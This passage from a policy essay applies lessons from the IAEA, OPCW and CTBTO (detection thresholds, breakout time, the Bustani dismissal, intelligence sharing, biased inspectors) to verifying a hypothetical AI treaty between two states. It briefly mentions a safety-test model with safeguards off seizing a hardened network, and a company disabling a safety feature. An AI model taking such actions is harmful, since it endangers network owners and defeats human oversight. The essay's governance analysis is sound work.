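Both disputes suggest that when inspectors report uncertainty, each side quotes the part that suits it. In Iran's case, Israel's foreign ministry said after the board's vote that Iran had a secret weapons programme, a claim that went well beyond the finding. When Grossi said he had no proof of such a programme, Iran's foreign ministry complained that he had admitted it too late.

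The Chinese case fits less well. Beijing quoted Floyd's earlier statement about detecting nothing. He later said that nobody could tell, which is much harder to exploit. China can still say that the CTBTO has not found a test, and Washington can say that something did shake the ground at 9:18, but neither can claim that the organisation agrees with it. Inspectors could therefore avoid some trouble by putting the detection threshold and the unexplained signals in the same sentence as the result. An ambassador could still quote only part of that sentence, but journalists and other governments would notice the omission more easily.

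Allies may also be less willing to support an accusation when the international body's finding is uncertain. PISM, a Polish research institute, wrote that no other government had confirmed the American charge by 17 February. NATO's members had publicly supported Washington over Russia's 9M729 missile, on which no international body had any data. The allies had had only eleven days to respond to the new charge, though, and they may have kept quiet because they did not want the United States to resume nuclear testing. Trump had announced in October 2025 that it would test "on an equal basis" with others, and China says the accusation is a pretext for resuming tests.

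### The last mile

Brundage calls the other difficulty the last-mile problem. Inspectors can follow large-scale enrichment but have much more trouble establishing whether a government has decided to build a weapon. Brundage's example is the disagreement between the United States and Israel over Iran.

Some decisions do leave evidence once people start to carry them out. Building a nuclear bomb requires specially shaped explosives, a neutron source and engineers to test them. In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort to develop a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Inspectors could thus establish a decision from the work that followed it, but their conclusion came twelve years later. A finding that late is of little use to a government deciding whether to attack within a week, though it helps historians.

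Sometimes a state has not made the decision that investigators are looking for. Iran's leaders may have wanted to stay close to a bomb without choosing whether to build one. If so, even complete access to their files would not have shown what they would do later. A state can also produce a forbidden result without deciding to. Rodgers and Bermudez describe an American safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly exploded with the force of 500 tons of TNT, and suggest that China might have had a similar accident in 2020. An AI developer could likewise train a model for ordinary programming and discover afterwards that it was good enough at hacking to break a ban.

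The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran dealt with the problem by limiting the country's uranium stock and enrichment capacity rather than trying to judge its leaders' intentions. Under these limits, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough uranium for a bomb if its leaders decided to build one. Other governments would have had that year, called the breakout time, to notice and respond. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Brundage thinks the crisis might not have happened if the deal had survived.

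### Threshold and decision in an AI dispute

For AI, the detection threshold would be the smallest hidden training run that inspectors could reliably notice. If 3 percent of B's million chips were unaccounted for over 100 days, under the chip accounts described earlier, B could hide a run of 10^26 operations. A treaty limit of 10^24 operations would then be one hundredth of the detection threshold, and an honest report on A's accusation would read much like Floyd's second statement.

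In AI, too, the link between computation and capability shifts, because better training methods keep reducing the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model. Inspectors would need to publish their threshold both as a number of operations and as the abilities a training run of that size could currently produce, and their estimate of those abilities would soon be out of date.

The decision would often concern a model that B already has. B's leaders might order the army to attack A's power grid with a legal model, or, in Brundage's example, a company might switch off a safety feature because it slows automated AI research. Brundage warns that the breakout time for some such changes could be hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous activities may still take months. AISI's hacking test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off took over a hardened company network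 in a median of 15.4 hours, suggests that the breakout time for cyberattacks would be short.

Limits on chips could not easily buy the year's warning that the Iran deal provided. If B's million chips all worked together at the speed assumed above, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in about three days. In practice B would need longer, because chips at distant sites cooperate poorly. To stretch the time to a year, B would have to make do with about 8,000 chips:

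10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 8,000

No country with a large AI industry would accept that. An agreement between A and B would have to let them keep their chips. It would have to rely on monitors that raise the alarm within hours and on governments that have decided beforehand how to respond.

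## What keeps an inspectorate independent

If monitors in State B's data centres raised an alarm, other governments would want to know who employed the people who interpreted their data. No inspectorate is fully independent, because the states it inspects also fund it, supply its staff and elect its head. But a treaty can make it harder for one state to use those ties to change a finding.

### Autonomy is only part of it

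Findlay (2020), in *The Role of International Organizations in WMD Compliance and Enforcement*, studied the "agency" and "influence" of the IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO. Agency is an organisation's ability to pursue its mandate with as much autonomy and capacity as possible, and influence is its ability to affect international outcomes. An autonomous inspectorate therefore still lacks agency if it can't afford instruments. It can also do excellent work and have little influence, as UN inspectors in Iraq did in 2003.

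In each organisation, a governing body of member states judges whether a state has broken the rules, and a secretariat gathers and analyses the evidence. Secretariat staff take an oath to serve the organisation rather than their own country. Findlay compares the governing bodies' judgments to impeachments, in which the language is judicial but the proceedings are political. India, for example, had usually been lenient towards Iran at the IAEA, but unexpectedly started voting against Iran in 2005 while seeking a nuclear agreement with the United States. Drafters can't prevent such bargaining in a governing body, so they try to keep it out of the secretariat.

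Findlay's evidence consists of very few episodes from the organisations' histories. They show how secretariats gained or lost freedom to act, but not how much any particular rule contributed. Formal powers seem to matter less than the willingness to use them. The IAEA's head can request a special inspection without asking the board, but the agency has carried out only one, in Romania at the government's invitation, and North Korea refused another.

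Secretariats have often gained powers after crises. When it emerged in 1991 that the IAEA had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, Hans Blix quickly proposed a stronger inspection system instead of defending the old one, and won approval for it before its opponents could regroup.

Findlay concludes that a secretariat protects itself best by becoming indispensable through technical excellence, practical help for member states and knowledge that few others have. Openly seeking power may backfire, and a secretariat must never completely lose a major power's confidence. Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob have even less faith in design, concluding in *WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (2021) that the success of arms control depends on the will of governments, especially the great powers, and not on the type or structure of the measures.

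Good rules could protect an AI inspectorate from everyday pressure but might not protect it from a determined United States or China. The OPCW's work on Syria is a partial counterexample, because it continued for years despite Russian opposition. But other powerful states supported and paid for that work, and the OPCW did much worse when its opponent was one of its main funders.

### How the United States removed José Bustani

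José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became head of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation for a second four-year term, which began a year later. In February 2002 the United States asked him to resign. It accused him of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale, among other things.

Bustani refused, so in March the United States put a motion of no confidence to the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two thirds of all Council members, or 28 of 41 (Stanič, 2004, *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*).

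Washington then called a special session of the conference of all member states, where a decision needs only two thirds of the votes cast. On 22 April the conference dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. That was 87 percent of the votes cast but 49 percent of the states that took part, so he would have kept his job under the Council's rule.

Bustani later alleged that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. Rigg makes the same charge in *The evisceration of a disarmament body* and adds that the OPCW had almost no reserves. Rigg, an OPCW editor who resigned in protest at the dismissal, believes Washington feared that Bustani's inspectors would fail to confirm its claims about Iraqi chemical weapons. Rigg's account is partisan. The dismissal came less than a year before the invasion of Iraq, which fits Rigg's explanation but doesn't prove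 it.

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision. In *Judgment No. 2232*, published in July 2003, the judges ruled that ending an official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political.

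The ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled the dismissal of the OPCW's head unlawful. It found the stated reason, a "lack of confidence", extremely vague, and held that officials cannot be independent if member states may dismiss them at will. Grave misconduct might justify removing a head, but only after a fair hearing before an independent and impartial body. These findings were enough to decide the case, so the tribunal did not rule on whether the United States had abused its power by threatening the OPCW's funding.

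Bustani won his lost salary, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. The OPCW had to pay, not the United States. The ruling came 15 months after his dismissal. The OPCW had a new head by then, and Bustani had not asked for his job back. The ruling therefore gave later heads a legal argument but little practical protection.

An AI treaty could include the tribunal's conditions from the start, require two thirds of all members to approve a dismissal, and limit the head to a single long term. Findlay suspects that Yukiya Amano, a later head of the IAEA, prioritized developing countries' concerns, such as cancer treatment, partly to secure re-election. That probably didn't harm inspections, but a head seeking re-election during the dispute between A and B would have a reason to avoid offending either state. These rules would not stop A and B from choosing a timid head in the first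 place.

### Money that a state can withhold

Most organisations in the UN system have had no real budget growth for decades, so they rely partly on voluntary contributions and on experts whom governments lend them free of charge. Critics can then accuse the donors of pursuing their own aims. Findlay suggests finding donors from many regions and political groups. Private money can also help. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, gave $50 million for an IAEA store of nuclear fuel in Kazakhstan. But an AI inspectorate's richest private donors would be the companies whose models it has to test.

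A funder can weaken an inspectorate without voting against it. The OPCW is currently short of money, largely because the United States has paid late. If the organisation lost a quarter of its €83 million budget for two years, it would need a reserve of about €42 million to carry on as before. A large reserve would make the inspectorate more independent of its funders, which great powers would probably see as a loss of control.

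A charge on AI chips could give the inspectorate a regular income. Developers and others have bought about 20 million chips, so charging $5 a year for each would raise $100 million, more than the OPCW's budget. The charge would be trivial for the owner of a $30,000 chip. But if governments collected it, they could withhold the money. If companies paid the inspectorate directly, they might threaten to stop when they disliked its findings. The treaty would have to let inspectors penalize non-payment, for example by refusing to certify a company's next chip purchase.

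### Inspectors who need their next job

The IAEA, the OPCW and the CTBTO generally limit staff to seven years. The OPCW applies the limit strictly, while the other two can rehire people after a year's break. The limit is meant to keep the bureaucracy from becoming entrenched and to give people from all member states a chance to serve. Findlay thinks the organisations lose too much expertise as a result, and that well-informed governments can exploit the gaps. If 100 inspectors each stayed for seven years and left at a steady rate, about 14 would leave every year and the average inspector would have only three and a half years' experience.

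Regular turnover would at least keep an AI inspectorate up to date with a fast-changing field. But inspectors who leave need other jobs, and the best-paid ones are at a few American and Chinese companies. By the Uppsala team's figures, a senior engineer there can earn several times as much as an IAEA or OPCW inspector. An inspector earning $130,000 who hopes to join such a company later has a lot to lose by offending it, even if nobody offers a bribe.

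The inspectorate could bar staff from working for an inspected company for a year after they leave, and pay them during that year. Paying 14 former staff $500,000 each would cost $7 million a year. The ban would make it harder for a company to reward an inspector immediately for a favourable report, though it would not remove the temptation. Higher salaries would also help, especially for the few engineers who read logs and test models.

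Governments can also put pressure on their own citizens who work for an inspectorate. Rigg claims that every OPCW director of administration up to 2007 was American, and that no American employee could get a contract extended without the US delegation's support. Findlay cites a claim that Iraq tried to place its own people in the IAEA's secretariat to spy on inspections. An AI inspectorate could exclude citizens of A and B from an inspection, as the chemical weapons rules do. But if A is the United States and B is China, that would exclude most of the people who know how the best models work. It might be better to pair Americans with Chinese colleagues under a leader from a third country, and to give governments no say in contract renewals.

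Inspectors can also fail without outside interference. Findlay blames the IAEA's failure in Iraq before 1991 on a culture that valued routine box-ticking over curiosity. An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake if it rewarded staff for the number of chips they counted.

### Whose laboratories, chips and tests

An inspectorate that sends its samples to one government's laboratory depends on that government for its findings. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, which Yukiya Amano raised money to modernise when he was Director General. All three organisations also use networks of laboratories, and the OPCW has tried to include laboratories from more regions in its network to answer suspicions of bias.

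The CTBTO gets much of its strength from data. Most of its members choose not to receive everything its sensors record, because they can't analyse it. Only the secretariat has all the historical and incoming data. Findlay explains this with principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) appoints another (the agent) to act for it. Over time, the agent may learn more about the job than the principal, and the principal then depends on the agent.

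Expertise would do little to keep an AI inspectorate independent, because the leading companies would understand their models better than the inspectors did, and the American and Chinese governments could ask those companies for help. But the inspectorate might still hold chip registers and fingerprint records from both countries, while neither government would have both sets. If it kept these records for years, each government would need it to find out about the other. Both would also have a strong reason to hack it.

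The inspectorate would need computers for testing models. At $2 per chip-hour, running 1,000 chips all year would cost about $17.5 million, which a body the size of the OPCW would struggle to pay. Independence would be harder to secure, because American companies design the leading chips and the US government can block their export. If the inspectors used only Nvidia's chips, China could claim that hidden features had changed the results, and the United States could say the same about Chinese chips. The inspectors could therefore run important tests on both. Cankaya's work on repeating a model's run suggests that different chips could give exactly the same output, so a mismatch would be a reason to investigate.

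Tests raise a similar problem. Other inspectors could not quickly produce anything like Zero Energy, the simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. If an international inspectorate borrowed such a test, it would also rely on the British government's judgment of what a realistic network looks like. It could start with borrowed tests, but it would need enough engineers to take them apart, change them and eventually write its own.

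### Why governments give inspectors their secrets

Inspectors have no spies, so they often rely on governments to tell them where to look. A government that has caught a rival cheating wants to expose the violation, but doing so may reveal how it found out. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. They recount that Germany released drone photographs of mass graves during the Yugoslav wars, which showed Serbian leaders what the drones could see. The leaders then had the graves destroyed and the evidence scattered.

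When a government removes sensitive details before publishing an accusation, it often removes the ones others need to check the claim. The accuser also usually has an interest in the outcome. If state A published only its conclusion that state B had trained a banned model, B's allies would have no reason to believe it.

An international body can receive sensitive material from governments and keep it confidential. A few specialists compare the material with other evidence, and the body publishes only its conclusions. After the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal adopted rules of this kind, the United States gave it intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president. According to Carnegie and Carson, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for protecting sensitive information.

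Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested how the IAEA's protection of secrets affected intelligence sharing and nuclear proliferation. They collected new data on when governments had disclosed intelligence to the agency, and analysed all known cases of proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of secrets, governments shared more intelligence, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. Their theory predicts this, because states have less reason to build secret plants when they expect their rivals to inform on them.

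The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. The IAEA began to rely more on outside information after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Cold War was also ending and the discovery of Iraq's programme had alarmed many governments. Any of these changes could have increased sharing or discouraged secret plants. Carnegie and Carson controlled for other influences, but they also argue that the end of the Cold War helped make the IAEA's reforms possible, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the reforms.

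An inspectorate's storage for confidential information doesn't have to be perfectly secure. An official at one international organisation said that members expected a few states with strong hacking skills to get into some of its systems. Governments still used the systems because they kept secrets from everyone else. This would reassure governments less in an AI dispute, because the accused state is likely to be among the best at hacking. A state that gave the inspectorate evidence would have to assume that the accused state might read it.

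Confidentiality also gives well-informed states power, because they choose which secrets to hand over. They have good reason to report their rivals and protect their friends. Suppose A and B each have ten hidden data centres, and inspectors find one in ten without help but half of those they receive tips about. If only A has good intelligence and it reports all ten of B's sites, inspectors will find five of B's and one of A's. B will then appear five times as dishonest as A, even though every finding is true.

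This imbalance might be smaller between the United States and China than it was between the United States and Iraq, because China also has a large intelligence service. Smaller states would be more exposed to it. An inspectorate could reduce the bias by choosing some sites at random and spending a fixed share of its time on them.

### Evidence that the accused may not see

Secret evidence protects the accuser's sources but makes it harder for the accused to defend itself. If A's informant says B trained a banned model at a certain site in April, B may be able to explain the site's power use or show that the informant was elsewhere. B can't do either if the inspectors say only that they have credible information.

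*Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) describes how relying on intelligence from governments damaged trust in the IAEA. When a government gives the agency a photograph of suspicious activity in another country, it often degrades the image first to hide how it was taken, which makes the photograph harder to authenticate. Russian diplomats began to criticize the agency's approach as "intelligence-driven", altering its own term, "information-driven". Iran's ambassador said that Western countries wanted to use the agency to enter the national security domain of developing states.

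A leak in late 2012 seemed to confirm the critics' fears. Officials of a country hostile to Iran's programme gave the Associated Press an Iranian document with calculations about the force of a nuclear explosion, and the AP published it. Hibbs thinks the IAEA had probably already seen the document, and that its staff had debated whether it was genuine. The public knew too little about where the document came from to judge it.

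Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, acknowledges that sharing intelligence creates risks for both inspectors and intelligence agencies, but considers it critical to effective verification. Acton argues that governments and inspectors can take steps to make sharing more common and less controversial. The earlier cases suggest several possible steps.

The simplest safeguard is to use secret tips only to decide where to look, and to publish what the inspectors then find themselves. If one state's tip leads them to a warehouse with 50,000 undeclared chips, nobody has to believe that state's informant. This works less well if the accusation concerns a past training run and the operator has deleted the files.

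Inspectors should also follow UNMOVIC's rule of accepting intelligence without supplying any in return. Even telling an accuser whether its tip was useful reveals something about the accused state's sites.

Carnegie and Carson point out that a record of rejecting bad tips can make inspectors more credible. An AI inspectorate could publish each year how many tips it checked and how many proved right. If it also named the government that supplied each tip, readers would learn whose intelligence to trust, but a government with a poor record might stop helping.

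For evidence that must stay secret, the treaty could borrow from British courts, which sometimes appoint a security-cleared lawyer to challenge material that the affected person may not see. The accused state could choose its representative from a list of experts that the accusing state had approved in advance. The representative could test the evidence for gaps and contradictions, but could not ask the accused state about the details without revealing them.

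Hibbs thinks the IAEA's credibility in critical cases ultimately depends on its head. In 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei rejected intelligence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and in 2011 Amano accepted intelligence about Iran's past weapons work. Both had to decide whether to believe powerful governments. Bustani's removal is also relevant, because a head is badly placed to reject an accusing government's evidence if that government can easily remove them.

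### When publishing a violation does harm

The organisations differ in how far their staff can go in accusing a state. The IAEA's head can present a case to the board. Under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties, only a member state can formally bring a case, although staff can raise concerns informally. The CTBTO, the test-ban body, has gone further in practice by publicly reporting North Korea's nuclear tests, even though North Korea never signed the treaty. Findlay explains that the secretariat could do this because North Korea had no allies to protect it and had clearly defied the Security Council. Neither condition would hold for a great power accused over AI.

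Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing a violation can weaken the rules in two ways. Other states may learn that cheating is more common than they thought and conclude they would lose little respect by joining in. Or they may feel threatened by the violation and break the rules to defend themselves.

One formal model involves a violator, a third state that can't see the violation, and a well-informed enforcer that can reveal or hide it. If the enforcer can punish the violator severely, revealing the violation may force it to comply. If the punishment is too weak, the violator continues and the third state may follow its example. The enforcer therefore does better to hide the violation when it can't reverse it and expects other states to respond with violations of their own.

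Carnegie and Carson compared the model with declassified American documents on nuclear programmes. They found that US leaders concealed violations that they thought were irreversible and likely to provoke others, and otherwise shared what they knew. The documents are good evidence of what officials were thinking, but case studies can't show how many states would have built weapons if the United States had disclosed the violations. The concealment also did harm, because states lose confidence in a treaty if they suspect that its strongest supporter hides violations.

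An inspectorate is more tempted to stay silent about a violation when it involves AI. If B has trained a banned model, nobody can be sure that B has deleted every copy, so the violation may be impossible to reverse. Announcing it could persuade A, and perhaps other states, to train similar models. But if the inspectorate hid the violation and A's intelligence service discovered it, governments would stop trusting the inspectorate's clean reports.

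The inspectorate should therefore not have to weigh these consequences during a dispute. The treaty could require it to send its findings to all members by a fixed date, without anyone's approval, and to leave out only details that would help others build the model. Governments could use the days before that date to agree on a response. A government that controls the timetable can hold up publication, as American officials reportedly did when they ordered a pause in CAISI's publications.

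### Why a biased inspectorate can still persuade

Supporters of an inspectorate usually want it to be strictly neutral, but research on why governments seek the backing of bodies such as the Security Council suggests that strict neutrality may not always be necessary. Carnegie and Carson cite Thompson's observation that the Council's membership and voting rules help it appear relatively neutral, but they also cite studies in which biased experts or mediators proved useful.

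A bias can be useful because a finding is most convincing when it goes against what the finder would prefer. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50 percent chance that B is guilty, and know how often each of three inspectorates accuses guilty and innocent states:

| Inspectorate | Accuses a guilty state | Accuses an innocent state | Belief in B's guilt after an accusation | Belief in B's guilt after a clean report |
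|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Leans towards B | 40% | 1% | 98% | 38% |
| Leans towards A | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |

An accusation from the accused state's friends is stronger evidence than one from a neutral body, and so is a clean report from the accuser's friends. The American-led search of Iraq after the invasion, which found no weapons stockpiles, was convincing because the United States had made the accusation. Blix's reports in 2003 might also have persuaded more people if they had known that he privately suspected Iraq of having the weapons.

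But a biased body gives its most convincing answer less often. If outsiders always believed the report they received, they would be right 85 percent of the time with the neutral inspectorate, about 78 percent with the one that leans towards A, and about 70 percent with the one that leans towards B. In this example, the neutral inspectorate's findings are therefore the most reliable overall, although a biased inspectorate can still produce a persuasive one. Bias can make a finding more persuasive only if evidence can still change the result, because outsiders would learn nothing from an accusation against B that the inspectorate would have made whatever it found.

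Outsiders also have to agree on which side the inspectorate favours. A's allies may think it favours B, while B's allies think it favours A. If it then accused B, A's allies would be 98 percent sure of B's guilt and B's allies only 70 percent sure. Findlay remarks that both Iraq and the United States criticised Blix, which may mean that he struck the right balance. This is weak evidence, since both sides would also criticise an incompetent inspector.

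An inspectorate could instead use two teams, one trusted by A and the other by B. If both teams accused B, outsiders could be about 99 percent sure that it was guilty. If both cleared it, they would put the chance of guilt at about 5 percent. These figures assume that the teams make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they examine the same logs. Even if their mistakes were independent, the teams would disagree in about half of all cases. Outsiders would then put the chance of guilt at 59 percent, close to their estimate before the inspection, and the inspectorate would still need a neutral team to resolve the disagreement.

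Because so many AI experts are American or Chinese, an inspectorate would probably have to employ people from both countries. It could then report whether its American and Chinese experts agreed. A Chinese engineer's confirmation of an accusation against China would be very persuasive, but the engineer might never be able to go home safely. An American who cleared China might lose any chance of a government job. The inspectorate would have to keep their names secret and offer them a long career elsewhere, which is hard to combine with a seven-year limit.
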